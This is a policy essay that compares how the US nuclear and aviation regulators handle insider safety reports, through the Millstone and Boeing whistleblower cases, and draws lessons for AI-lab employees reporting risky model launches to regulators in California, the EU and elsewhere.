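The NRC calls an insider report an "allegation", meaning an unproven claim that something is improper or inadequate in an activity the agency regulates. Its staff follow the NRC directive *Management of Allegations* (2024), under which no allegation is too minor to accept. A worker can write, call or speak to any NRC employee, and staff can also identify allegations in newspapers or on social media. They accept nothing off the record. If an anonymous caller's number is displayed, the person answering should note it, tell the caller and ask whether the NRC may call back.

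That employee passes the allegation to a coordinator, who convenes an Allegation Review Board chaired by a senior manager. An investigator and a lawyer should also attend if the allegation involves deliberate wrongdoing or retaliation. The board decides how much each concern matters for safety, who will look into it and roughly how long that should take. Staff generally do not check an allegation or discuss it with the plant's owner until the board has met.

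The table gives the NRC's targets, counted from the day it receives an allegation. The six-month goal comes from the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* and does not apply to complex safety concerns or to cases of wrongdoing or retaliation.

| Step | Target |
| --- | --- |
| An employee passes the allegation to a coordinator | 5 days |
| The review board meets | Normally 30 days |
| The NRC writes to the reporter, restating her concerns | Normally 30 days |
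| Staff finish evaluating a simple concern | 6 months |
| The board looks again at an allegation that is still open | 6 months, then about every 4 months |
| The reporter hears how an open case is going | At least every 180 days |

If an AI agency worked to these targets, its board might not discuss the evaluator's report until nine days after the launch. The NRC moves faster when an allegation involves an "overriding safety issue", a danger that needs immediate action to protect the public. Managers can then act before the board meets, and staff immediately ask the owner to investigate and fix the problem.

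Another NRC rule would help the evaluator even more. Staff are supposed to evaluate an allegation before any licensing decision it affects. If AI models needed a licence before release, a similar rule would require officials to deal with her report before approving the launch. As things stand, the company can release the model before officials have finished with her report.

### Who checks the claim

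The board can send the NRC's own engineers or inspectors, refer suspected wrongdoing to the Office of Investigations, or ask the owner to investigate. The Office of Investigations opened 90 cases and closed 98 in fiscal year 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Investigations Are on the Rise* (2026).

Resident inspectors, who work full-time at a plant, hear about open allegations there. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #8*, inspectors who investigate an allegation do not learn who made it, but the directive lets staff share the name with an assigned inspector who needs it. An inspector can look at a suspect pump on an ordinary round, so the owner may never find out that anybody complained. The EU AI Office cannot pass off a demand for one particular test result as routine in this way.

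Asking the plant's owner to investigate an allegation is more controversial. The NRC argues that the owner has the main responsibility for safety and can quickly reach the people, equipment and documents involved. But the owner might guess who complained, hide evidence or clear itself. In 2009 POGO, a government watchdog group, objected to a policy of referring "as many allegations as possible" to owners and wanted as few as possible referred.

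The current directive still favours asking the owner "whenever possible and appropriate", but says staff should generally avoid doing so if the request would expose the reporter, if it could compromise an investigation, or if the allegation concerns the senior managers who would receive it. When they do ask, the owner must explain how independent and well qualified its reviewers were and how it chose whom to interview. NRC staff then verify part of the answer themselves, for example by checking that the documents it cites exist.

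The evaluator's complaint is about a decision by executives, so the exception for senior managers would probably apply. But if there is an overriding safety issue, the NRC will normally contact the owner despite these exceptions, and it may disclose the reporter's identity if it has to. The evaluator would therefore have the least protection in the cases where the NRC responds fastest.

When NRC staff finish evaluating concerns, they write to the person who raised them, describing what they did and concluded about each one. California's Attorney General does not have to reply to the evaluator. The NRC can punish an employer for retaliation but cannot restore a worker's job or pay. To seek those, she has to complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. Aviation divides the work the same way. The NRC evaluates her safety concern regardless of what the Labor Department does.

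### How many allegations the NRC confirms

The NRC received 268 allegations in 2023 and 261 in 2024, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. Most contain one to three separate concerns. A review board can discuss each allegation in person, which would be impractical with the 27,000 tips that reach the SEC, roughly a hundred times as many.

Over five years the NRC substantiated about 22% of concerns about reactors and 47% of those about nuclear materials, which hospitals, fuel factories and many other businesses use. The figures for 2024 were lower, at 18% and 39%, though some of the materials concerns were still open. Materials concerns may be easier to confirm because some are simple, such as when a consumer sends the NRC a link to an unlicensed radioactive gunsight for sale online.

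A substantiation rate of 22% leaves 78% of reactor concerns unsubstantiated, but those concerns were not necessarily false. Staff can close a concern because they have too little information to decide. They also count a concern as unsubstantiated if the worker had her facts right but those facts did not amount to a safety problem or a violation. Allegations come from companies as well as workers, and companies reported 48% of the concerns about deliberate wrongdoing in 2024.

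The NRC confirms allegations much more often than it takes formal action on them. Its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated with Regulatory Response* lists only three allegations at operating reactors, from January 2022 to June 2026, that led to a violation, an order or a similar step. Over nearly the same period, its *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* lists more than 50 with at least one confirmed concern, counting only the plants from Arkansas Nuclear One to Palo Verde in its alphabetical list. The tables do not seem to define a response consistently, so the comparison is rough. Some owners had probably fixed the problem by the time the NRC confirmed it, which is good for safety even though it produces no penalty.

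The NRC punishes companies and individuals fairly often. It took 71 escalated (more serious) enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, mainly violation notices and fines, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Most of these cases probably began with inspections or companies' own reports.

The number of allegations from a site can also reveal a problem that no single allegation proves. The NRC counts allegations from people at each site, adjusts for workforce size and looks more closely at any site with an unusually high number. In 2024 the typical operating site produced three, but the Saint Lucie plant produced 20, up from four the year before. A team then interviewed about 75 people in the plant's operations organisation and found that senior managers' behaviour had left most operators unwilling to raise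 nuclear safety concerns through their chain of command. Allegations also rose at the Quad Cities plant, from three to 11, but inspectors spoke to 179 people there and judged the working environment adequate.

An AI office could do the same with far fewer reports. If it received five reports from one lab's staff in three months and none from its competitors' staff, it would have good reason to ask whether that lab's internal channel still worked. The office would need to record which company each report was about and know roughly how many people worked there.

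### George Galatis and the spent fuel

A 1996 internal document at Northeast Utilities, Millstone's owner, reported that 38% of employees did not trust management enough to raise concerns willingly, according to Time's *Nuclear Warriors*. About two dozen people at Millstone claimed that the company had fired or demoted them for raising safety concerns, and the NRC fined the company in two of those cases. One of the two cases involved Paul Blanch, an engineer who suffered company-wide harassment after discovering that some of Unit 3's safety instruments did not work properly.

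In March 1992, George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company, took a bundle of papers to his colleague George Betancourt, according to Time. The papers concerned refuelling at Unit 1, the oldest of Millstone's three reactors. Nuclear fuel stays hot after it leaves a reactor, so plants keep it under water in a cooled pool. Galatis was worried about full-core offloads, in which workers move the entire core into the pool.

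Northeast had to show the NRC that the plant could still cool the fuel if its most important cooling system failed. Galatis saw that the company had instead analysed the failure of a much less important system. If Unit 1 lost its main cooling with a full core in the pool, the backup systems might not remove enough heat. The NRC had not noticed the error, according to Time.

He pressed the issue inside the company for years. In 1995 he and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC, alleging that Northeast had knowingly run Unit 1 in violation of its licence for about 20 years and intended to continue, and that it had used false statements to get earlier licence changes. They asked the agency to refuse the company's pending request to amend the licence's refuelling terms, according to NRC (1996).

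| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| March 1992 | Galatis shows the problem to Betancourt |
| 1995 | Galatis and We the People petition the NRC |
| 8 November 1995 | NRC staff hold a public meeting near the plant |
| By 2 January 1996 | The NRC's inspector general has reported on Galatis's allegations |
| 4 March 1996 | Time puts Galatis on its cover |
| 17 July 1998 | Unit 1 closes permanently |

At the November meeting, staff discussed the safety of full-core offloads and the company's request. They would not discuss how Northeast had run the plant, because the inspector general and the Office of Investigations were looking into it.

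All three reactors shut down during 1995 and 1996. In 1996 the NRC ordered independent oversight of how the company handled its employees' concerns. That handling was the reason a problem like this could stay inside the company for so long. Unit 1 permanently ceased operation in July 1998, according to the NRC. Units 2 and 3 eventually restarted, and The Day's *NRC to do special inspection at Millstone* describes them as the site's two operating reactors.

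### What the NRC already knew

The inspector general, who investigates the NRC's own conduct, found deficiencies in how the NRC had handled technical concerns about Unit 1's refuelling and fuel pool. The office also found information indicating that operators had run the pool's cooling system for about ten years in an arrangement that no plant procedure covered.

Time reported that the NRC had missed the error in Northeast's safety analysis, but its headline accused the agency of a different failure, "routinely waiving safety rules" to keep plants' costs down. An insider such as Galatis can point out a problem that staff have missed, but another report of the same facts may change nothing if staff already know about the problem and have decided to tolerate it.

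Staff might have known that Millstone was moving full cores into the pool but not realised that the analysis behind the practice was wrong. The inspector general's criticism strongly suggests that they should have acted sooner, but poor handling of a concern does not prove that they deliberately ignored a danger.

An AI agency could make the same mistake if it tested a model before launch and grew used to the company's explanations. Its staff might read the evaluator's report, recognise a problem they had already discussed with her employer, and dismiss it as already known. The NRC's current rules make this harder by requiring the branch chief to agree with the reasons for closing each concern and staff to explain those reasons to the person who raised it.

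### Whether Galatis closed the plant

An engineer petitioned in 1995, all three Millstone reactors had shut down by the end of 1996, and one never restarted, so it is easy to credit him with closing the plant.

But his petition was about refuelling at Unit 1, so it alone does not explain why the other two stopped. Blanch's discovery at Unit 3 suggests that Northeast's problems went well beyond one pool. Reactors like these also must stop to refuel, so a shutdown alone does not show that a regulator forced it. Unit 1 closed permanently more than two years after the magazine cover, when the reactor was 27 years old, and its owner would also have had financial reasons to close it.

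The argument that the NRC acted only because outsiders embarrassed it is much stronger if it includes the petition. Galatis had spent about three years on the problem before he joined a citizens' group and petitioned the agency, and only then did its staff have to discuss full-core offloads in front of the plant's neighbours. The Time cover cannot have started the process, because it came after the public meeting, both investigations and the first shutdown.

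Most likely, the NRC needed both Galatis's analysis and the publicity to act. His analysis supported a specific claim that Unit 1 was violating its licence, and journalists would have had only a general complaint about a badly run company without it. Their coverage made the claim hard for the NRC to ignore. If the case had stayed out of the press, Galatis might have become one more Millstone employee who said he had suffered for speaking up.

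A public petition would be risky for the evaluator. SB 53 does not explicitly protect disclosures to the public, and even the NRC may stop protecting the identity of someone who goes public. A petition would also be slow. NRC staff currently aim to acknowledge a petition for action against a company within 90 days and to propose a decision within another 120 days.

### Licences, inspectors and written limits

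Northeast needed a licence to run Unit 1 and the NRC's approval to change the licence's terms on refuelling. Galatis could therefore cite a rule, and the NRC could withhold its approval. The evaluator's company needs nobody's approval to release its model or rewrite its safety framework.

A licence also puts the burden of proof on the company. Northeast had to show that its cooling would work, so a serious gap in its analysis was a problem for the company even if the pool had never overheated. California would instead have to persuade a judge that the evaluator's company was breaking the law.

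The licence depended on written limits that an engineer could check. Physicists can calculate how much heat a full core gives off, so an engineer can determine whether the backup systems can remove it. Nobody has an agreed way to calculate how much a model helps someone who wants to make a pathogen. Officials could still set a limit, such as requiring a filter above a certain test score, and the evaluator could then report a breach even if her company's framework had never mentioned such a requirement. But the company would dispute the choice of score, with a much stronger argument than Northeast would have had against the heat calculation.

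Resident inspectors let the NRC check a claim without first asking the company's permission. In late 1999, more than a year after Unit 1 had closed permanently, the NRC still had a resident inspector assigned to it. The NRC can also send more inspectors quickly. The Day reported that a five-member NRC team was at the plant the week after an unplanned outage stopped both of Millstone's remaining reactors. An independent evaluator inside an AI company could see just as much, but under a voluntary arrangement the company could end that access.

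Fees supplied about $912 million of the NRC's 2025 budget, roughly 60 times CAISI's funding this year. The agency oversees thousands of users of nuclear materials and 95 reactors, each of which receives thousands of hours of inspection, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. A fee on frontier developers could pay for a much smaller system for AI without taking money from other public services.

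The NRC can also order a reactor to shut down. It grades every reactor each year on a five-level scale, and a reactor in the lowest grade has to shut down, according to NucNet. No reactor was in the bottom three grades for 2025. The agency can easily tell whether an owner has obeyed, because a resident inspector can see if the reactor is running. An official who ordered a company to stop using a model internally would have no such simple check, since the company could keep a copy running on computers the official didn't know about.

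Even with all these powers, the NRC let the problem at Unit 1 go on for years, or about 20 years if the petition was right. Inspectors tend to check what their instructions cover. According to ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Vol. 8 No. 7*, the NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had left spent fuel pools out of its standard inspection programme, which concentrates on damage to the core while the fuel is inside the reactor. AI inspectors whose checklist began with a model's public release could similarly overlook internal use, and would then depend on someone like Galatis to report it.

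## Boeing employees' reports to the Federal Aviation Administration

A new airliner needs an airworthiness certificate before it can carry passengers, so the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can act on an insider's report while the aircraft is still in the factory. But the FAA has relied on Boeing's own employees for much of its checking, and it has usually responded much less forcefully to employees' reports than it did when a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024.

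### Two investigations of one complaint

AIR21, a law enacted in April 2000, protects aviation workers who report safety violations to their employer or the federal government. It originally covered airlines and their contractors and subcontractors, according to OSHA (2003), the Labor Department agency that investigates retaliation. It now also covers aircraft makers and their suppliers, according to the current text in OSHA's *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century*. A contractor who helps build aircraft can therefore have protection that SB 53 does not give contractors at AI companies.

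The report must concern an actual or alleged violation of aviation safety law or of an FAA order, regulation or standard. The San Francisco Public Press suggested broader protection when it listed aviation among the fields where federal law protects reports about practices that break no law. But aviation has far more rules than AI does. The FAA counts a company manual as a standard once it has accepted or approved it, so a worker can report a breach of her employer's manual.

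The Labor Department decides whether the employer punished the worker, and the FAA investigates the safety claim. The Labor Department must also send the FAA the allegations and the substance of the evidence in each retaliation complaint, so a worker who complains only about losing her job still alerts the FAA.

John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in Charleston, South Carolina, used both routes in January 2017.

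| Step | Limit in AIR21 | Barnett's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worker complains of retaliation | 90 days after it happens | 16 January 2017 |
| Labor Department investigates | 60 days | Found for Boeing in 2020 |
| Either side may ask for a hearing | 30 days after the findings | Barnett appealed |
| Labor Department judge hears the case | "Expeditiously" | Set for late June 2024 |
| Labor Department issues a final order | 120 days after the hearing | None before he died |
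| FAA investigates the safety claim | None | 61 days |

OSHA took at least 18 times as long as the law allows to decide Barnett's complaint, counting from the filing date in the *Barnett v. Boeing 2021 AIR 00007 First Amended Complaint* (2024) to the first day of 2020, the year of the finding according to WeMoral's *John Barnett*. Barnett's lawyer, Rob Turkewitz, told WBUR (2024) that the case had lasted seven years by the time it had a trial date. Barnett died by suicide in March 2024, on the morning he was due to resume his deposition.

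An AIR21 complainant has no right to a jury, according to National Law Review. The 180-day rule in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would have allowed Barnett to ask a federal court for a jury in July 2017.

The FAA finished more than two years before the Labor Department, even though only the Labor Department had a deadline. The FAA's task was easier in some ways because it could count parts and compare records with procedures, while OSHA, part of the Labor Department, had to judge why managers had treated Barnett as they did.

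### Barnett and the missing parts

Boeing marks defective parts with a red tag or red paint and keeps them in a secure area until someone decides what to do with them. Barnett was responsible for those decisions in Charleston. He later testified that production staff had received keys to the area, that he had found red-painted scrap on the production line, and that his superiors had told him to falsify records of lost parts. He said that when he insisted on finding the parts or telling the FAA they were missing, he was told that the company would report nothing to the agency.

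He complained to the FAA on 19 January 2017. FAA staff interviewed workers in the secure area and examined records. The results, set out in a memo of 21 March, appear in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024). The FAA concluded that Boeing staff had not followed approved procedures and that 53 defective parts were lost. Boeing had researched 45 records by then and had 176 left, so the final number of lost parts may have been higher.

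The count came from Boeing's own investigation, which the FAA reviewed, much as the NRC often reviews investigations by plant owners. Even so, within nine weeks it had confirmed an important part of what Barnett had said.

It is less clear what changed. The published part of the FAA's finding does not mention a fine or a halt to deliveries over the lost parts. It also does not confirm Barnett's claim, in Corporate Crime Reporter's *John Barnett on Why He Won’t Fly on a Boeing 787 Dreamliner*, that workers had installed several aft pressure bulkheads with significant defects. These bulkheads help hold air in the cabin. Seven years after the finding, FAA auditors found that Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, did not properly control scrap parts that left its secure areas.

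Boeing told Fortune that it had reviewed and addressed Barnett's concerns, and that engineering analysis had found no effect on aircraft safety (*The Boeing whistleblower testified for 12 hours before his suicide*, 2024). This is consistent with the FAA's findings, because the FAA had found broken procedures and lost parts, not an unsafe aircraft. But Boeing's engineers could not have examined the 53 missing parts. At most, they could have analyzed what would happen if someone had installed them.

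### Salehpour and the fuselage gaps

Boeing builds the 787's fuselage from large sections of carbon composite and fills small gaps between them with thin spacers called shims. Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer who worked on the 787 in 2021, says that workers used excessive force to fit the sections together. He warned that this could eventually cause the fuselage to break apart in flight, according to *FAA investigates fresh concerns from Boeing whistleblower about the 787* (Rose, 2024).

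Salehpour's lawyers wrote to the FAA's head, Michael Whitaker, on 19 January 2024. They say Boeing ignored his warnings so that it could get aircraft to market quickly, according to Aviación al Día's *FAA probing Boeing whistleblower's quality claims on 787, 777 jets* (2024). The FAA opened an investigation in March, and Salehpour went public on 9 April. About nine months after the investigation began, an FAA investigator told one of the lawyers, Debra Katz, that the final report was finished.

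Katz, a lawyer, understood from the investigator's comments that the FAA had substantiated many of Salehpour's concerns, according to AirlineGeeks' *Lawyer Calls on FAA to Release Report on Boeing 787*. This is her interpretation of a conversation, and the FAA had not released the report when she wrote to ask for it. Without the report, outsiders cannot tell which claims the agency accepted or whether it made Boeing change anything as a result.

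The FAA already knew about the gaps. Boeing had stopped delivering 787s for 14 months in 2021 and 2022 after inspections found them, according to ch-aviation's *FAA probes new whistleblower's claims re B777, B787 safety*. AirlineGeeks puts the pause at nearly a year and attributes it to the FAA. Either way, Boeing needed the FAA's agreement to resume deliveries. So Salehpour's most useful contribution was his claim about how workers closed the gaps.

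Boeing has a serious technical answer. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to its engineers, the force they apply leaves gaps no wider than 0.005 inches, about the thickness of a sheet of paper, 99% of the time. They also said that the composite skin resists the kind of fatigue that weakens aluminium. FlightGlobal reports that a full-scale test simulating 165,000 flights found no fatigue in the composite structure. The Chronicle's *Boeing says no 787 safety risk after whistleblower raises troubling claims* reports that nearly 1,000 787s were flying with such gaps and that the company had seen no related problem in service.

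Hart-Smith, a former Boeing engineer whom managers had sidelined for criticizing the 787's design, felt some kinship with Salehpour but still defended the aircraft, according to The Daily Herald's *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*. His view deserves some weight because he had little reason to favour Boeing.

Boeing accepts that it had to eliminate the gaps to meet the aircraft's specification but denies that they were dangerous. The FAA could act without deciding whether the gaps were dangerous, because each aircraft must match its approved design.

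### What the FAA leaves to Boeing

The FAA delegates some certification and monitoring to Boeing employees, who act for the agency while Boeing pays them. People who know the aircraft well can therefore raise objections, but their employer has influence over them. In 2022 two such engineers asked for a re-evaluation of work on the 777 and 787, and their union alleges that Boeing retaliated with bad performance assessments. Andrada (2024), in *FAA Investigates Boeing’s Alleged Retaliation Against 2 Engineers Who Conveyed Safety Concerns*, reports that the union took the case to the National Labor Relations Board in April 2024 and that the FAA was investigating the alleged retaliation.

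The FAA has sometimes taken delegated work back. It stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, over production defects. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some again, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks. On 17 July 2026 the FAA (2026) restored Boeing's authority for all aircraft of both types, citing eight months of consistent production quality.

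Boeing also had considerable freedom in how it inspected its own work. The FAA approved the company's main procedures in advance, but Boeing only had to notify the agency of changes to more detailed instructions. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the FAA objected in 2016 to a policy that let mechanics accept certain tests without the required authority. In November 2017 the agency sent three more letters about quality controls and complained that Boeing was using unapproved documents to get around approved ones. Boeing promised corrections, but by January 2019 it was planning to cut about 900 inspector jobs. In May 2021 the FAA was still objecting to the removal of inspections.

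SB 53 has the same weakness because it also depends on self-assessment. A regulator that relies on a company's records needs some assurance that whoever made them checked the work. The FAA told Boeing in 2021 that a quality department cannot verify the results of a test it has not witnessed.

The FAA told Senate staff that mechanics inspecting their own work appeared to have an inherent conflict of interest, but that the practice could succeed with the right training and surveillance. It also said that Boeing had corrected the problems described in the 2021 letter. The FAA took no action on aircraft already in service that had left the factory under the old inspection system.

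Boeing could also prepare for many of the FAA's visits, because the agency usually gives one to two weeks' notice of a routine audit. Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton, alleges that after receiving notice of an inspection in June 2023, the company moved about 80% of some 60 improperly stored parts out of sight. He reported a related problem through Speak Up, Boeing's internal reporting channel, and says that after months with no apparent action, his report went to the managers he had complained about. If he is right about the parts, an employee's phone call to the FAA during the inspection could have revealed more than another audit would have.

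### How the FAA handled complaints

DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), a Transportation Department audit published in October, called those processes "not effective". The audit found that the FAA had not shown how it would resolve allegations of undue pressure on Boeing workers who act for the agency, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024). The inspector general made 16 recommendations.

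The audit also found that the FAA's own audits were "not comprehensive enough" to identify key discrepancies (Shepardson, 2024, *US says FAA oversight of Boeing production 'not effective'*). Senator Tammy Duckworth, who chaired the Senate's aviation safety subcommittee, objected that the FAA had classified obviously systemic concerns as isolated ones (Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*). That mistake is especially damaging to insiders' reports, because each worker usually sees only one part of a factory. Somebody at the agency has to notice that Barnett in Charleston and Mohawk in Renton are describing the same kind of failure.

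The Seattle Times examined 728 safety complaints made to the FAA from 2020 to 2023. The agency found violations in about 8.5% of the cases and dismissed nearly 40% before any fact-finding, according to FLYING's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Many Whistleblower Complaints*. The FAA's reasons for dismissing complaints included insufficient information and repetition of earlier allegations. The agency disputed parts of the analysis and said it investigates more complaints than the newspaper claimed, according to AVweb's *Report Finds FAA Ignores Majority Of Whistleblower Complaints*.

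AVweb describes these complaints as being against Boeing, but they probably cover the whole industry, because they average 182 a year and the FAA counted only 11 whistleblower reports about Boeing in 2023. As with the NRC's unsubstantiated concerns, a complaint that led to no finding of a violation was not necessarily false.

### After the door plug

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 over Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely. The FAA grounded 171 similar aircraft the next day and began a special audit of Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems on 8 January. On 24 January it barred Boeing from expanding MAX production. It capped output at 38 aircraft a month, compared with the up to 52 737s a month that Boeing had produced in 2018.

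About 35 FAA staff worked on the audit for six weeks, roughly as many people as the EU AI Office has to evaluate advanced models. Boeing got about 48 hours' notice. The audit found 97 alleged violations at Boeing and 21 at Spirit, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). The Renton factory already had at least 18 audits a year before this one.

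Some workers had known about these problems for a long time. One mechanic took a one-inch piece of a ruler out of his wallet to measure a gap on a door. He had used it for at least three years and was teaching a trainee to do the same. He said workers had reported that they lacked a proper tool, but nothing had changed. Another worker had asked for a correction to his written instructions and was told there was no time.

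The FAA took 62 days after the accident to send Boeing its findings, compared with 61 days for Barnett's complaint, so it investigated the insider's report about as quickly. But it grounded aircraft and restricted production within 19 days of the accident, before it had finished investigating. After Barnett's complaint, it confirmed that 53 parts were missing and is not known to have taken any comparable step over them.

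A grounding based on one employee's account would be harder to defend than one based on a failed panel. The FAA could see that the panel had failed and that similar aircraft might have the same fault, while the missing parts Barnett reported might never have been installed on an aircraft. Still, a regulator that needs this much certainty will usually act too late to prevent the first accident.

In February Whitaker gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems, and the company submitted one on 30 May. He told the Senate in September that the FAA had also commissioned an independent analysis of possible reforms to quality control and delegation (Whitaker (2024)). In a staff survey in May, only 47% of Boeing's respondents answered favourably when asked whether their teams kept up standards under schedule pressure.

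The FAA received 126 reports about Boeing from the accident on 5 January 2024 to the end of May, compared with 11 in all of 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Whistleblower Tips to FAA Soar Since Door Panel Blowout* (2024). That is about 28 times the 2023 rate. Use of Boeing's internal channel also grew, by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 according to the company's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024), and by 220% over the whole year according to its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025).

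Reports rose 28-fold because Boeing was encouraging staff to speak up, the press was paying attention, and workers could see that the FAA was finally acting, not because Boeing's factories had become that much worse. Some of the new reports may have repeated one another, but much of what people reported in spring 2024 was probably already true in 2023, when the FAA was hearing from fewer than one Boeing whistleblower a month. No report about the door plug appears to have reached the agency before it failed.

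Congress changed the protections for aviation whistleblowers in May 2024 but did not add awards like those for auto safety tips, according to Schweller's *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections* (2024).

### Action without an accident

The FAA does not always wait for an accident, and the 787 provides most of the counterexamples.

| FAA action | Where the information came from | Had there been an accident? |
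| --- | --- | --- |
| Barred delivery of 787s containing metal slivers | Barnett's report, then an FAA audit | No |
| Controlled the restart of 787 deliveries, 2022 | Inspections that found gaps | No |
| Investigated missing 787 wing inspections, 2024 | An employee, through Boeing | Yes, but on another model |
| Ordered repeat 787 wing inspections, 2026 | Boeing's own investigation | None known |
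| Grounded 737 MAX 9s and limited MAX production, 2024 | The door-plug failure | Yes |

The metal slivers are the best evidence that an insider's report can be enough to make a regulator investigate and act without a crash. According to Big Think, Barnett reported the slivers to the FAA, its own audit substantiated his claims, and the agency told Boeing not to deliver any more aircraft that contained them. Boeing had decided that the slivers were not a safety problem on aircraft it had already delivered, about 800 by Barnett's count, and those stayed as they were.

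The missing wing inspections are weaker evidence. An employee told Boeing that workers might not have completed required checks where the 787's wings join its fuselage, and the company informed the FAA in April 2024. The agency began investigating whether staff had falsified records, according to FLYING's *FAA Launches Investigation Into Boeing 787 Production Line*. No 787 had crashed, but the door-plug failure three months earlier had given both Boeing and the FAA strong reason to take a report seriously. The expected result was slower production rather than a grounding.

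De Vries (2026) reports in *FAA Orders Repeat Wing Inspections on Boeing 787s Over a Manufacturing Defect* that the 2026 order requires airlines to keep inspecting a wing joint on some 787s because badly filled gaps there can lead to fatigue cracks. The order shows that the FAA will impose costs on airlines over a danger that engineers have found on their own, but it does not vindicate Salehpour, because he did not complain about this joint.

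In none of these cases did the FAA ground aircraft or limit production based only on an insider's report. The FAA seems to find it much easier to hold back undelivered aircraft than to stop airlines from using the ones they have. A delivery halt inconveniences Boeing and its customers, but it strands no passengers, and the FAA can impose one by withholding certificates. Like an undelivered 787, the evaluator's model has not yet been released, but her company does not need a certificate to release it.

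## Developers and staff outside a regulator's jurisdiction

Barnett, Boeing's Charleston factory and the FAA were all in the United States, so the FAA could look into the missing parts without asking another government. In AI, the insider, the developer and the regulator may be in different countries. A Californian developer may employ safety staff in London and hire testers in India, and a company in China may train a model that Europeans use.

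When a report crosses a border, there are three separate questions: whether any law protects the reporter from her employer, whether the regulator has authority over the company, and whether it can obtain evidence or enforce an order where the company is. For example, if an evaluator outside the EU reports her employer to the EU AI Office, the Office may have authority over the company, but EU law would not protect her job, and the Office may be unable to obtain test results held in California.

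| Route | London employee of a Californian developer | Contractor in India testing for that developer | Engineer at a Chinese developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Attorney General | Authority over the company, probably no protection | Authority over the company, no protection | Doubtful authority, no protection |
| EU AI Office | Open, but no EU protection | Open, but no EU protection | Open, with authority over European sales, but no EU protection and little access to evidence |
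| UK bodies | Good protection, no power over a release | No protection or power | No protection or power |
| Chinese regulators | Little authority, serious legal danger | Little authority, serious legal danger | Open, with power over services in China but weak job protection |

### A London employee of a Californian developer

Suppose one of the evaluator's colleagues in London has read the same test results and launch plan. According to the Institute for Law & AI, California's whistleblower law governs only employees whose contracts are under Californian law. His contract is English, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect him. His letter could still be as useful to the Attorney General as the evaluator's, because the company is in California and an American court can usually make it produce documents that it controls abroad.

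British law protects him quite well. The Employment Rights Act 1996 covers a worker who reasonably believes that his report is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to anyone's health or safety. The danger may be in the future or in another country, and he need not predict more than 50 deaths. The Act also overrides any contract term that would prevent a protected report. If the company dismissed him, he would have seven days to ask a tribunal to continue his pay until the full hearing.

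His difficulty is finding someone to tell. Outside the company, he gets protection most easily by reporting to a body on an official list, which consists mostly of regulators. AISI does not appear to be on the list. The Health and Safety Executive is listed for dangers to the public that arise from people's work, but its inspectors know far more about factories than about virology tests.

If he writes to California or Brussels instead, he must meet stricter conditions. He must reasonably believe the information is substantially true, and he must not be acting for personal gain. He must normally have told his employer first, or have good reason to fear doing so, and a tribunal must find the outside report reasonable. He would therefore be wise to write to his manager about his concern on the first day and to California's Attorney General soon afterwards. That way he could keep British legal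 protection while reporting to a state that has authority over the company.

### A contractor in India

A contractor at a testing firm in Bengaluru has much less legal protection. SB 53 excludes contractors even in California, and the Institute points out that evaluation firms get no protection for taking part in a government investigation either. If she answered a question from the Attorney General's staff, her firm could lose the contract. India's 2014 whistleblower statute concerns misconduct by public servants, so it would not help her.

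The SEC might reward an AI insider who works outside the US, but US securities law probably would not protect her from retaliation. According to AIWI, about 20% of the SEC's whistleblower awards in 2021 went to people outside the US. But in 2014 a federal appeals court refused to apply the programme's retaliation protection to a compliance officer at Siemens's Chinese subsidiary, because the case was essentially foreign.

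Her main defence is anonymity, which the EU AI Office's tool offers to people anywhere in the world. US trade-secret law, however, gives her more protection if she reports to California. Since 2016 it has given immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, solely to report a suspected violation of law. The immunity is not limited to employees, but it does not mention foreign officials. She might therefore be sued for sending the AI Office test results that she could safely send to California. The evaluator faces the same risk. Either of them could reduce it by telling the AI Office which results to demand instead of attaching them.

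The contractor may also not know which safeguards the company has promised or when it plans to launch, because the company can send her a model and a set of questions without telling her either. She could report an alarming score, but someone else would have to connect it to the missing filter.

Neither she nor the London employee would gain much by writing to Chinese regulators, who could block an American service in China but have no authority over its launch elsewhere. Passing trade secrets to a foreign government is also punishable by up to 15 years in prison under US law.

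### How the EU reaches a developer abroad

The AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before doing so. The representative must check that the company has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years, and give the AI Office the information it needs to assess compliance. The Office can send its questions to the representative instead of the company.

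A representative with reason to think that the company is breaking the Act must resign and immediately tell the Office why. But the company pays the representative and may control everything it sees. An insider who knew that the documentation was false could tell the Office which parts to check.

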